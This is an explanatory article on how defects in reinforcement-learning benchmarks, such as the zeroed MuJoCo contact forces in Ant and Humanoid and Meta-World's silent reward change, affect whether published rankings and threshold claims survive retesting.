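# When bugs in AI safety benchmarks invalidate published conclusions

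## What a benchmark result depends on and what it means for a conclusion to survive

A benchmark consists of a fixed set of tasks and the software that runs and scores them, and researchers use it to compare AI systems. Safety benchmarks measure, for example, how often a simulated robot hits an obstacle or how often a language model writes toxic text. Researchers and developers cite the scores as evidence that one training method is safer than another, or that a system stays within an agreed level of risk.

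Several layers of software produce a benchmark score, and any of them can contain a defect, meaning a fault in the benchmark's code, data or outside software that makes it measure something other than what its documentation describes. A defect can change every number in a paper without changing its conclusions, or change a single number and reverse the main finding. To tell which has happened, readers need to know how the score was produced and what the paper concluded from it.

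### From a simulator step to a table

Several well-known safety benchmarks come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error in another program, called the environment. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) described a software library from OpenAI that gave environments a common interface. At each step, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation (what the agent can sense) and a reward (a number for how well the task is going). An episode is the series of steps from a starting state to an end. The goal is to maximize the expected total reward per episode.

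Reward by itself is an awkward way to express safety. A designer can subtract a penalty for each collision, but too small a penalty leaves the agent unsafe and too large a one may stop it learning anything. In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed keeping a separate count of unsafe events, the cost, and holding it under a limit. This is constrained reinforcement learning, and they stated the problem as

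$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$$

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. *r* and *c* are the reward and cost at step *t*, 𝔼 is the average over many episodes, and *d* is a limit that a person picks. The same paper introduced Safety Gym, a benchmark with 18 constrained environments, one for each combination of three robots, three tasks and two densities of hazards.

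Its main results table reports a "violation" score of 0.026 for an algorithm named PPO-Lagrangian. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is a common learning algorithm that does not account for cost. The Lagrangian version adds a penalty on cost and adjusts the size of the penalty during training to keep the agent's cost within the limit.

The figure begins in MuJoCo, the physics engine that Safety Gym uses to compute motion and contact, including the robot's position after each action. Safety Gym's own code then checks whether the robot has done something unsafe, such as entering a marked hazard zone. The cost for that step is 1 if it has and 0 otherwise. The environment returns the cost in a separate field from the reward, so a training program that reads the wrong field would miss it.

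An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a limit of 25 allows the robot to be doing something unsafe in 2.5 per cent of them on average. Ray and colleagues averaged the episode costs at the end of training, subtracted 25, and set any negative result to zero. They then divided by the same excess for plain PPO. If PPO-Lagrangian averaged 26 and PPO averaged 65 (invented figures), the result would be 1 divided by 40, or 0.025. Last, they averaged over all 18 environments and three random seeds for each. A seed is the starting value for a program's random numbers, and different seeds give different training runs. So 0.026 summarises 54 runs of PPO-Lagrangian. It also depends on the plain PPO runs in the denominator, so a fault affecting only PPO's cost would change every other method's violation score.

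Wrappers are small programs that sit between the physics engine and the learning algorithm and adjust an environment's inputs, outputs or episode length. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the maintained successor to OpenAI Gym, which by default applies a wrapper that ends episodes after a set number of steps. Such a default can change the result of a comparison. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, compared versions of PPO on 56 Atari games and found that three strong ones differed significantly on nine of them. One version ran on the old Gym library, which allowed longer episodes than Gymnasium did. When the researchers set the same maximum episode length, three of the nine differences disappeared.

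Each of these layers is also a dependency, meaning outside software or a service that a benchmark needs in order to run, and dependencies change. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, warns in its documentation that MuJoCo's exact behaviour shifts slightly between releases because the order of arithmetic operations differs. According to the *Reproducibility and Determinism* page for Isaac Lab, a different robot simulator, identical results for rigid objects are guaranteed only on the same hardware and engine version.

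Evaluations of language models depend on much the same chain, without the physics engine. A harness sends prompts to the model, gives it any tools it may use, and records what it does. A scorer then grades the output. The scorer may be a few lines of code that look for a correct answer, or a second trained model, called a scoring model, that often runs on another company's servers. If that company updates the scoring model, identical outputs can receive different grades.

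### Absolute scores, rankings and thresholds

The Safety Gym table supports three kinds of claims. An absolute claim is about the size of a number, such as PPO-Lagrangian earning 0.24 of plain PPO's reward. A ranking claim puts methods in order. Ray and colleagues concluded that Lagrangian methods did better than Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm designed to keep within cost limits, which contradicted the paper that had introduced CPO. A threshold claim is about whether a method met a limit. The Lagrangian methods more or less kept to the cost limit, and CPO broke it in nearly every environment.

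These claims can depend on one another. CPO earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian, 0.784 against 0.24, but Ray and colleagues ranked it lower because they placed every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it. Their ranking therefore depends on the threshold result.

Two defects can affect results differently, as an invented example shows. Suppose that two methods, Alder and Birch, each train a delivery robot, and that each method's score is its robot's number of collisions per episode, with a limit of 25. When the benchmark works correctly, Alder scores 18 and Birch scores 23. If the code counts the robot's first touch of the floor as four collisions, both scores rise by four. If instead the physics engine misses collisions at high speed, and only Birch's robot drives fast enough for this to matter, only Birch's score falls.

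| Invented benchmark | Alder's cost | Birch's cost | Safer method | Within the limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working correctly | 18 | 23 | Alder | Both |
| Adds 4 to every episode | 22 | 27 | Alder | Alder only |
| Misses fast collisions | 18 | 15 | Birch | Both |

The floor-contact defect makes both absolute scores wrong and pushes Birch over the limit, but it leaves the order intact. The high-speed defect changes only one number, yet it reverses the order, and nothing in the table would look odd to a reader. The damage therefore depends less on the size of a defect than on whether it affects the methods alike and how close the scores are to each other or to a limit.

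A method's cost can fall very close to the safety limit. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) presented a newer safety benchmark in the same tradition, also with a cost limit of 25. They trained each method with ten seeds, scored the final policies over 128 episodes, and counted a method as safe if its cost stayed below the limit. On one navigation task, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 34.3 at a cost of 24.9, the best result among the safe methods. FOCOPS earned 37.2 at a cost of 25.1 and so counted as unsafe. On this task, where plain PPO has a cost of 100, a cost just 0.2 lower would have made FOCOPS the best safe method.

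Chance alone can change a ranking. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argued that a ranking needs margins of error that are accurate and do not overlap. They tested eight algorithms on 14 classic environments. When every environment counted equally, the usual way of estimating those margins became reliable only at about 100 seeds per algorithm and environment. Highly cited papers often use one, three or five. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues found that the margin of error was about 40 per cent of the average score in either direction with three seeds, and about 22 per cent with five. Large gaps need fewer runs, and the gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods on cost was large. But where the differences in the original ranking were within the noise, a different order in a later experiment may not reflect a defect in the benchmark.

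### Repeating an experiment

Someone has to redo the experiment to learn how a defect affected a conclusion. There are several ways to do this.

A re-run uses the original code. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, saw little value in running the same program on the same hardware, since only the person running it has changed. Such a re-run can expose a misreported number, but it will repeat any defect in the benchmark. A re-run on a corrected benchmark is far more informative, because the correction is the only change, but it can take a lot of work. If the fault was only in the scorer, researchers can re-score saved outputs. If the agent trained in the faulty environment, it learned from the fault, and they must retrain it. They also need the old code and its dependencies to still work.

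In a re-implementation, researchers write the method or the benchmark again from its published description. If the new version agrees with the old, it supports the finding more strongly than a re-run can, because the finding no longer depends on one program. Disagreement is harder to interpret. Hundal and colleagues repeated a study of the best settings for DDPG, a learning algorithm, using a different implementation of it, and two of the study's three findings changed. For example, the original study had reported that one network size beat the alternatives, but in the repeat a smaller network did just as well. Hundal and colleagues attributed the differences to the choice of implementation and did not call the original results incorrect.

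A re-implementation may also fail because the new code is wrong. In the Atari comparison, three implementations of PPO reached superhuman scores in half of their trials, and two did so in fewer than 15 per cent. When Hundal and colleagues reported this, the developers of Tianshou, one of the two weaker implementations, traced the problem to a misleading code example in their own repository. A researcher who had followed that example and failed to match a published PPO result could easily have blamed the publication. A failed re-implementation is therefore a reason to look for the cause, and it counts against the original claim only once someone has traced the failure to the original work.

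A port moves an existing benchmark onto a new dependency, such as another physics engine. Tomilin and colleagues tested one of their ports, a task in which a four-legged robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. They trained PPO-Lagrangian on their version and on the older Safety-Gymnasium version it descends from. Both runs ended with a reward near 3,000 and a cost around 25, but the new version reached its plateau after about 1.0 million steps and the old one after about 1.9 million. The two engines resolve contacts differently and the two PPO programs also differed, so the test could not isolate the cause. Tomilin and colleagues treated it as a sanity check, which can show that the broad behaviour carries over but not that old and new scores are interchangeable. They stated that scores on other tasks, which they had deliberately made harder, are not comparable with published ones.

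### Four verdicts on a claim

None of these repeats needs to return the same numbers to support a conclusion. Gundersen separated three degrees of reproducibility: the raw outcome is the same, or the outcome differs but the same analysis leads to the same reading of it, or both outcome and analysis differ and the conclusion still holds. Survival of a conclusion is closest to the loosest of these, with the extra condition that the defect is gone. A claim that came from a defective benchmark then gets one of four verdicts:

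- Survived: someone repeated the experiment without the defect, and the claim holds as its authors made it, even if the numbers moved.
- Weakened: the claim holds only in part, for fewer tasks or by a smaller margin.
- Overturned: the repeat shows the opposite, or finds no effect where the authors reported one.
- Never retested: nobody has published a repeat without the defect, so the claim may be true or false.

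Each claim in a paper gets its own verdict. Suppose a paper used the invented benchmark with the floor-contact fault. After a re-run on the corrected version, its claim that Alder is safer than Birch would survive, but its claim that Birch breaks the limit would be overturned.

### The version-number promise

Readers can more easily judge whether a conclusion survives if they can tell that the benchmark has changed. In 2016 Brockman and colleagues guaranteed that in OpenAI Gym "any changes to an environment will be accompanied by an increase in version number". They explained that results from before and after a change are not comparable. For example, CartPole-v0, the first version of a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, would become CartPole-v1 if its behaviour changed.

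This standard is demanding, and it is fair to hold later benchmarks to it. Towers and colleagues state it more softly for the successor library, as a convention that changes in behaviour "should" bring a new version number. The Farama Foundation keeps some old versions of its MuJoCo environments available so that people can reproduce earlier work, but it has dropped version 1 and earlier.

Even a strictly maintained version number covers only part of what a result depends on. The current MuJoCo environments, version 5, work with any engine release from 2.3.3 onward, so two laboratories can both report "v5" and have run slightly different physics. A dependency can also change while the environment's code stays the same, which is how contact forces went missing from two of MuJoCo's most widely used robots. In other cases, a benchmark's own maintainers fall short of the 2016 promise, as when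 the maintainers of the robot-arm benchmark Meta-World replaced a reward function and kept the old version number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises researchers to save the environment version with every run, along with the full configuration, the exact code revision and the seed.

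## Missing contact forces in the MuJoCo Ant and Humanoid tasks

Ant and Humanoid are simulated robots that come with OpenAI Gym and its successor, Gymnasium. Ant has to run forward on four legs and Humanoid on two, and both lose reward for hitting things hard. After a 2018 update to the MuJoCo engine, that penalty could be zero whatever the robot did, and the task's name did not indicate this. Neither task is a safety benchmark, but Safety Gym also runs on MuJoCo, and the Farama Foundation estimates that hundreds or even thousands of papers have used Gym's MuJoCo tasks.

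In versions 2 and 3 of Ant, the agent receives 111 numbers at each step. The first 27 are positions and velocities, and the other 84 are contact forces, with three numbers for force and three for torque (twisting force) on each of 14 parts of the model. Humanoid's agent receives 376 numbers, 84 of which are also contact forces, according to EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)*, the documentation of a separate re-implementation of the tasks.

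The contact forces also enter the reward. With the default settings on Gymnasium's *Ant* page, the reward for one step is

$$r = 1 + v - 0.5\,\lVert a \rVert^2 - 0.0005\,\lVert F \rVert^2$$

The 1 is a bonus for being "healthy", which for Ant means the torso is between 0.2 and 1 metre above the ground. *v* is the forward speed in metres per second, *a* is the eight torques the agent applies to the joints, and *F* is the contact readings, each limited to between −1 and 1. If all 84 readings were at their limit, the contact penalty would be 0.042 per step, or 42 points over a full episode of 1,000 steps. Strong agents score several thousand points on Ant, so the penalty is small, and losing 84 of the agent's 111 inputs is potentially the bigger change.

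### How the readings became zero

Gym copies contact forces from a MuJoCo field called `cfrc_ext`. *Exploring reinforcement learning techniques for discrete and continuous control tasks* (2023) reprints Humanoid's observation code, which reads this field and joins it to the positions, velocities and other measurements.

Older versions of MuJoCo filled in the field automatically. According to the change list on *mujoco.org*, the engine's website at the time, MuJoCo 2.0, released on 1 October 2018, stopped running the function that computes the field (`mj_rnePostConstraint`) by default. The function ran only when a robot model contained a force-related sensor that needed the result, and anyone else who wanted the numbers had to call it directly. The developers listed this among improvements to speed and stability, and it saved computation for users who never looked at those forces.

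Gym read the contact forces from a field in MuJoCo's data but did not call the function that fills it, so the values stayed at zero. The robots still moved correctly because MuJoCo continued to compute contacts when simulating their motion.

The contact forces were all recorded as zero, but nothing crashed because the field still existed and held the right number of values. Zero is also a valid reading for a foot in the air. The penalty, computed from the squared forces, was therefore also zero. Agents could still learn to run from positions and velocities alone, so a researcher who saw scores rising had no particular reason to suspect a fault.

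The version numbers also stayed the same, despite Brockman and colleagues' promise, because the change came through a dependency and nobody had edited the environment. So two laboratories could both train on "Ant-v2" but give their agents different observations and rewards.

### The advice to downgrade

In 2019, a user named pratikac posted *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* on GitHub, which hosts Gym's code, and pointed out that an ant standing on the ground should register some contact. Others replied that Humanoid had the same problem, and one of them asked whether the developers had meant the reward to differ between engine versions.

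A Gym developer first suspected that an earlier change to Gym had caused the problem, then proposed staying with the old version of MuJoCo unless there was a compelling reason to upgrade. Users objected, and one suggested two alternatives that would have kept the newer version. The developers chose to require the old one. They acknowledged that this stopped people from using Gym's MuJoCo tasks with MuJoCo 2.0, but said the tasks "don't really work with mujoco 2.0 anyway".

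This protected anyone who installed the version Gym required, but it did not fix the tasks, and anyone who overrode the requirement got zeros for the contact forces without a warning. When a second user reported the zeros in OpenAI Gym's *Observation in Humanoid/Ant-v2*, a maintainer closed the thread in favour of an older one. Another user objected that contact forces were part of the reward and should stay the same across supported combinations of engine and Python library. A user also posted a workaround in the thread that gave the same rewards as the old engine in their own test, but warned that only the exact versions used in a paper could guarantee matching its results.

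In an appendix to *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020) warned against using MuJoCo 2.0 with Gym versions up to at least 0.15.4, the latest at the time. They wrote that Gym wrongly set the contact forces to zero, which made results "incomparable to previous works". The paper introduced TQC, a learning algorithm designed to stop agents from overestimating the reward their actions will bring. Kuznetsov and colleagues used MuJoCo 1.5 for their experiments and published a list of every software package they had installed.

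They blamed Gym, though MuJoCo's developers had made the change. It is fair to attribute the problem to either one, since MuJoCo's developers had announced the change and explained how to get the forces back, and Gym's developers had not acted on it. A reader who saw only a paper's main results would not have learned about the change or Gym's failure to act on it.

The fault was still affecting users in February 2022, when JamesKCS (2022) reported in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* running Ant for 10 million steps with random actions without seeing a non-zero contact value. The user had MuJoCo 2.1.0, which installation instructions by then recommended, and argued that developers should not treat the old reports as settled just because downgrading worked. JamesKCS believed the old engine needed a paid licence and ran poorly on computing clusters.

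MuJoCo had been a commercial product, but another user replied that older versions now had a free licence. JamesKCS installed MuJoCo 1.5 and ran a million steps, and this time many of the contact readings ranged from −1 to 1. So a working configuration existed in 2022, but finding it took an experienced helper and several failed attempts.

### Version 4 and a flawed experiment

Gym's developers released version 4 of the MuJoCo tasks in 2022, built on a new Python library from Google DeepMind, which had acquired MuJoCo. The developers could compute the contact forces again, and they added them to Ant as an option, `use_contact_forces`, which was off by default.

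Gym's developers left the contact forces off by default in Ant-v4 because, according to the *0.24.0* release notes, switching them on had produced "significantly worse performance" in an experiment. They also wrote that users should expect the same training curves from version 4 as from version 3. With the default settings, the agent in Ant-v4 received 27 observation values and no contact penalty. This was the task that people had been running by accident on Ant-v3 with MuJoCo 2.0, except that Ant-v3 had also included the contact forces as a row of zeros.

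In December 2022 a contributor, Andreas Kallinteris, pointed out that the experiment had compared two different reward functions. Only the runs with contact forces in the observation had the contact penalty in the reward. A lower score in those runs could therefore mean that the extra inputs made learning harder, that the agent was losing points for its contacts, or that it had learned a different way of moving because of the penalty. A maintainer, rodrigodelazcano, agreed that the original justification was wrong, apologized and planned to run better experiments that weekend, according to a copy of the discussion in Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*.

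Under the reward formula, the deduction cannot exceed 42 points per episode, so it cannot directly account for a gap of hundreds or thousands of points. It could still have changed what the agents learned, perhaps by discouraging them from putting their feet down hard early in training. Testing this would require runs that change the observation and the reward separately.

Neither maintainer in the discussion wanted a new version at that point, and Ant-v4 kept its default. rodrigodelazcano thought updating the documentation would be enough, and the other maintainer then proposed a note explaining the difference between versions.

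### What version 5 repaired

Version 5 was released with Gymnasium 1.0.0 on 8 October 2024, six years after MuJoCo 2.0. By default, it again includes the contact forces in Ant's observation and the contact penalty in its reward. It also removes six of the 84 contact values, so Ant-v5 has 105 observation values instead of 111. Those six belonged to the fixed world that the robot stands on and had been zero in every version.

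| Ant version and engine | Observation values | Contact readings | Contact penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2 or v3, MuJoCo 1.5 | 111 | Working | Working |
| v2 or v3, MuJoCo 2.0 | 111 | All zero | Always zero |
| v4, default settings | 27 | Left out | Left out |
| v4, contact forces on | 111 | Working | Working |
| v5, default settings | 105 | Working | Working |

In Humanoid, the contact penalty had still been stuck at zero until version 5, which calculates it correctly. The Farama Foundation announced several other fixes at the same time. Some were for bugs that were unrelated to the contact readings and had affected even researchers who stayed on the old engine.

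One was in Walker2d, a two-legged robot that moves in two dimensions. According to Gymnasium's *Walker2D* page, its left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and its right foot 0.9 in versions 2, 3 and 4. Version 5 sets both to 1.9, so the right foot slides less easily. Kuznetsov and colleagues had avoided the contact-force fault by using MuJoCo 1.5, but they ran version 3 of the tasks, so their Walker2d scores for every method came from a robot with mismatched foot friction.

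Another bug gave several of the robots, including Ant and Walker2d, the "healthy" bonus on every step, even when they had fallen over. By default an episode ends as soon as the robot becomes unhealthy, so the bug should add one point per failed episode, a tiny part of a good agent's score. That point is a much larger share of the reward for an agent early in training that falls after a few steps, which may be why the Farama Foundation reports faster learning after the fix.

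The developers also corrected some of the diagnostic information that the tasks return with the reward. In Ant, the entry for the control penalty had sometimes contained the contact penalty instead. This error did not affect the agent's reward, but a researcher who plotted that entry would have plotted the wrong quantity.

In Pusher, a robot arm has to push an object to a target. Collisions between the arm and the object stopped working properly under a later engine, MuJoCo 3.0.0. In OpenAI Gym's *Fix for the collision problem in the pusher environment*, a contributor traced the fault to a single line of the file that describes the robot and its surroundings. The line gives a sphere a density of 0.00001, roughly a hundred-thousandth that of air if the units are kilograms per cubic metre. According to Gymnasium's *Pusher* page, version 5 makes the object denser than air. It also bases two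 parts of the reward on positions after each physics step, whereas earlier versions used positions before it.

Gymnasium's developers handled the old version of Pusher more safely than Gym's developers had handled Ant. They marked Pusher-v4 as incompatible with MuJoCo 3.0.0 and later, and EnvPool's developers note that it now stops with an error on those versions. A researcher who upgrades the engine therefore gets no score from Pusher-v4, instead of a plausible score like the one Ant-v2 gave.

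Old results are still tied to the old tasks. In June 2025 Gymnasium's developers moved versions 2 and 3 into a separate package, because the Python library they need, mujoco-py, is no longer maintained. EnvPool still accepts the name Ant-v3, but runs it on MuJoCo 3.6.0 with 111 observation values that include contact forces. Its documentation also lists 27 observation values for Ant-v5, while Gymnasium's has 105. This may be a documentation error, but if it is accurate, the name Ant-v5 now covers two different tasks.

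### Comparisons inside one version

In 2019, one user in the GitHub thread asked whether anyone could still trust papers that used these tasks with MuJoCo 2.0. Another user, tarod13, answered that comparing their scores with scores from earlier engines was pointless, but that comparisons between methods in the same set-up were as valid as any others because every method had faced the same task. That task may have been harder than the earlier version, tarod13 added, since the agents had less information.

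The first user accepted this but still worried that several papers might find that method Y beats method X under MuJoCo 2.0, even though X was better under MuJoCo 1.5.

The two users were defending different claims. If a paper concludes only that Y beat X on the software it used, tarod13 is right that the missing forces don't invalidate the conclusion. But readers take a result on "Ant-v2" to be about the documented task, in which the agent can sense contact and is penalized for it. For the conclusion to hold on that task, losing the contact forces must affect X and Y in much the same way, or Y's lead must be larger than the difference in how they are affected.

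The missing contact forces may not have affected every method alike. A method that copes badly with large observations might have benefited from having 84 fewer useful inputs, while one that used the contact readings to time its steps would have done worse. The little evidence available does not show whether the altered task was easier or harder. tarod13 expected less information to make it harder, but the experiment behind version 4 found better scores without contact forces, and the change in reward makes that finding hard to interpret.

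The scores that Kuznetsov and colleagues reported on the intact engine suggest which rankings would be vulnerable. They trained each method with ten seeds. On Ant, TQC averaged 8,010 points, ahead of two established algorithms, SAC with 6,160 and TD3 with 5,680. Removing a penalty of at most 42 points would not directly change this order. But SAC led TD3 by only 480 points, and each method's scores had a standard deviation of around 1,000, so the two could switch places if one depended even moderately more on the contact readings. TQC's lead of 1,850 points over SAC was statistically significant, and only a much larger effect would remove it.

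Comparisons across papers are less reliable, and nobody in the thread defended them. Researchers often save computing time by copying a rival method's score from an earlier publication. Kuznetsov and colleagues did this in one comparison, between TQC's best scores and those of ARS, a simple search method. The ARS paper dates from March 2018, before MuJoCo 2.0 existed. On Humanoid, TQC's best score was 13,163 and the published score for ARS was 11,600. Kuznetsov and colleagues had stayed on MuJoCo 1.5, so neither score came from the version with missing forces. If they had upgraded, the two scores would have come from different tasks, and the margin would have been hard to interpret.

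No published study appears to have restored the contact forces and rerun the Ant and Humanoid comparisons made under MuJoCo 2.0. It is also unclear how many papers are affected, because the forces were missing only for researchers who upgraded from the MuJoCo version Gym required, and a paper that gives only the name "Ant-v2" does not show which version the researchers used.

A retest on version 5 would not clearly show whether the missing contact forces changed the ranking of methods, because that version also changed the healthy bonus, and either fix could change the ranking. A better test would change only the contact forces. EnvPool's `post_constraint` setting switches its tasks back to the observations they gave before version 5. If it isolates the contact readings, as its name suggests, a researcher could train two methods with the setting on and off and see whether the same one performs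 better both times. The contact penalty would need a separate test, because the version 4 experiment went wrong by changing the observation and the reward together.

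## Meta-World: a reward function replaced without a new version number

Meta-World is a set of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks. It is a general benchmark that does not score safety, but it is included because researchers have measured how a change to it affected a ranking, which they have not done for Ant and Humanoid.

In each task, an agent controls a Sawyer robot arm to do something like open a drawer, press a button or put a peg in a hole. Researchers often train one agent on many tasks at once, using either a set of ten called MT10 or the full set of 50, called MT50. The score is the agent's success rate, averaged over the tasks. The reward guides training but isn't part of the score, so changing the reward can only alter the score by altering what the agent learns.

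### New rewards under the old benchmark names

Meta-World's original rewards, now called V1, all came from one template. It rewarded the agent for moving the gripper above an object, lowering it, closing it, lifting the object high enough to clear any wall, and carrying it to the goal. The developers adapted this template to the other tasks by removing steps. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas et al., 2025), which some of the original developers co-wrote, reports that these rewards worked reasonably well for some tasks, but that for others, optimizing the reward never produced an agent with a high success rate.

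That was a defect in the benchmark, because a low score could come from a weak learning method or a bad reward. In 2021 the developers replaced the rewards for all 50 tasks. The new rewards, V2, assign a value between 0 and 1 to each of several conditions, such as whether the gripper is holding the object, then combine the values and multiply by ten. On the pick-place task, in which the arm moves an object to a target, the V1 reward ranges from slightly below zero to about 1,200 per step, while the V2 reward ranges from 0 to 10.

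McLean and colleagues' description of Meta-World's history as one of "undocumented changes" is a little harsh when applied to the reward function change. Meta-World's developers announced the change to their mailing list as "Meta-World V2" several months after adding it to the public code, and explained why they had made it. Individual task names also ended in "-v1" or "-v2", according to the Farama Foundation's *Reward Functions* page.

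When the reward function changed, the names MT10 and MT50, which researchers use in their results tables, stayed the same. The developers had no regular release schedule and told users to install the latest code from GitHub. To reproduce the original paper, users had to install a particular revision, which the Farama Foundation's instructions identify by its 40-character commit hash. Gym's developers promised a new version number whenever a single environment changed, but a benchmark that averages over 50 environments needs a version number for the whole set.

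### Large rewards and value estimates

The multi-task methods in this case build on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action, meaning the total reward that should follow from it. Apart from a bonus for varied behaviour, the network learns by reducing the squared error

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(Q(s,a) - (r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'))\big)^2\right]$$

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the estimated value of action *a* in situation *s*, *r* is the reward for that step, and *s*′ and *a*′ are the next situation and action. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

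Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent earns the same reward at every step indefinitely. The value is then 100 times the reward, or 120,000 for a reward of 1,200 and 1,000 for a reward of 10. An estimate that is 1 per cent too low is off by 1,200 in the first case and 10 in the second. After squaring, the larger error counts 14,400 times as much. If a single network had to learn one task on each scale, nearly all of its training would go toward reducing error on the task with large rewards.

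V2 keeps rewards on similar scales across tasks, and McLean and colleagues found that every multi-task method they tried had a higher success rate with it. They also found much lower error in the value estimates of a multi-task version of SAC, and concluded that better value estimates probably explain the higher success rates. The lower error is weak evidence for this, since smaller rewards produce smaller errors even when the estimates are no better in proportion. V2 also changed which behaviour earns reward. Training on V1 rewards rescaled to a common range would separate the effect of that change from the effect of scale.

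### MOORE against Soft Modularization

Soft Modularization, a method from 2020, splits a neural network into modules and trains a second network to set how much each task uses each module. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Mixture of Orthogonal Experts* (Hendawy, Peters and D'Eramo, 2023) introduced MOORE, which trains several small networks to represent the robot's situation. MOORE forces these representations to differ, and each task mixes them in its own proportions.

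The published success rate on MT10 for MOORE, the newer method, is 88.7 per cent, which is 16.9 points above Soft Modularization's 71.8 per cent. But MOORE's score came from V2 rewards and Soft Modularization's from V1. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Soft Modularization* (2020) also reports less training for MT10, at 15 million steps, than the 20 million Hendawy and colleagues used for MOORE.

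McLean and colleagues reimplemented both methods and a third, PaCo, in a single codebase and trained them on both sets of rewards. They used the settings from the original papers and ten seeds. They compared the methods by interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results so that one or two extreme runs have little influence.

| Success rate (%) | MT10, published | MT10, V1 | MT10, V2 | MT50, published | MT50, V1 | MT50, V2 |
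|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 (V1) | 71.4 | 84.9 | 61.0 (V1) | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| PaCo | 85.4 (V2) | 26.2 | 73.6 | 57.3 (V2) | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| MOORE | 88.7 (V2) | 61.4 | 83.2 | 72.9 (V2) | 61.2 | 65.3 |

On MT10 with V2 rewards, Soft Modularization scores 84.9 and MOORE 83.2, so MOORE's 16.9-point lead has become a 1.7-point deficit. With V1 rewards, Soft Modularization leads by 10 points.

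Most of the swing comes from the change in rewards. The new implementation of Soft Modularization scored 71.4 on V1, almost exactly the published figure, which is good evidence that it is faithful to the original. Switching it to V2 added 13.5 points. The new implementation of MOORE scored 5.5 points below its published 88.7 on V2, and nobody has explained why. If MOORE's published score is right, MOORE still leads Soft Modularization on V2, but by only 3.8 points.

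Neither of these small gaps is likely to be significant. McLean and colleagues' tables give no margins of error, but earlier papers offer a rough guide. MOORE's ten original runs on MT10 had a standard deviation of 5.6 points, and ten runs of Soft Modularization on V2 in another paper had one of 4.2. The standard error of the difference between two such averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{5.6^2}{10} + \frac{4.2^2}{10}} \approx 2.2$$

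A gap normally has to be about twice the standard error, or 4.4 points here, to count as significant. The deficit of 1.7 and the lead of 3.8 are both smaller than that, which overturns the claim that MOORE beats Soft Modularization on MT10. The original gap of 16.9 was more than seven times the standard error, so more seeds or better error bars would not have exposed the problem.

The evidence on MT50 is less clear. MOORE's published lead over Soft Modularization was 11.9 points (72.9 against 61.0). With both methods on V2, Soft Modularization leads by half a point in the table above, which is well within the noise. But in a second table, McLean and colleagues give MOORE's score as 72.0 instead of 65.3, which would put MOORE ahead by 6.2 points, probably a real difference. Their text describes the two methods as on par, which fits the lower score. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the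 MT50 claim is somewhere between weakened and overturned.

### The baseline in MOORE's own paper

The 16.9-point lead appears only when a reader combines two papers, a mistake Hendawy and colleagues did not make. Their MT10 table gives Soft Modularization a score of 63.0, copied from *PaCo* (2022), rather than 71.8. Because earlier papers had used V1 rewards, fixed goal positions or both, *PaCo* reran the older methods on V2 and said so in a footnote.

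MOORE's paper therefore compared two methods on the same rewards, so checking the reward version would have revealed no problem. MOORE led by 25.7 points. But McLean and colleagues' implementation of Soft Modularization scored 84.9 on V2, almost 22 points more than PaCo's developers had obtained, and the reward change can't explain that difference.

Some of it may come from the length of training. PaCo's developers stopped every method at 20 million steps, when Soft Modularization was still improving, having gained more than six points over the last five million. Differences in the code or settings could account for the rest. PCGrad, another 2020 method, which adjusts the network's updates when two tasks pull in opposite directions, shows a similar pattern. PaCo's developers measured it at 61.7 on MT10, slightly below plain multi-task SAC, whereas McLean and colleagues found that PCGrad and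 Soft Modularization were the two best methods on MT10 with V2 rewards.

Comparing methods within one set-up, the safeguard described in the Ant-v2 discussion, was not enough here. The older method still scored too low, apparently because the baseline was weak. Hendawy and colleagues' claim to the best results on Meta-World depended on such baselines and does not hold on MT10.

Other claims in their paper hold up better. They reported that MOORE beat PaCo by 3.3 points on MT10 and 15.6 on MT50. In the new implementations, MOORE still leads, by 9.6 points on MT10 and at least 6.9 on MT50. They also found that MOORE did better on both task sets than a version without the step that forces its small networks to differ. Both versions used the same code and rewards, so neither the reward change nor a weak baseline from another laboratory affects this result, though no one seems to have repeated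 the comparison.

### Why PaCo fell short of its published score

PaCo learns a shared set of network parameters, and each task combines them with its own weights. Its developers reported 85.4 on MT10, and McLean and colleagues got 73.6. Both used V2 rewards, so a change in the reward function can't explain the 11.8-point gap.

The most likely explanation is a safeguard in PaCo's training procedure. In multi-task training, the error on one task sometimes explodes and ruins the shared parameters for all the others. When this happens, PaCo leaves that task out of the update and resets that task's weights. The developers also tested PaCo without this step, and its average fell to 71.6, with a standard deviation of 25.7 instead of 4.5. McLean and colleagues' second table lists 71.6 as PaCo's published score, which suggests that they implemented the version without the safeguard. If so, their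 73.6 replicates a weaker variant and does not cast doubt on the original 85.4.

On V1 rewards, PaCo scored only 26.2 on MT10. Its score fell far more than those of the other two methods, perhaps because larger rewards make exploding errors more common.

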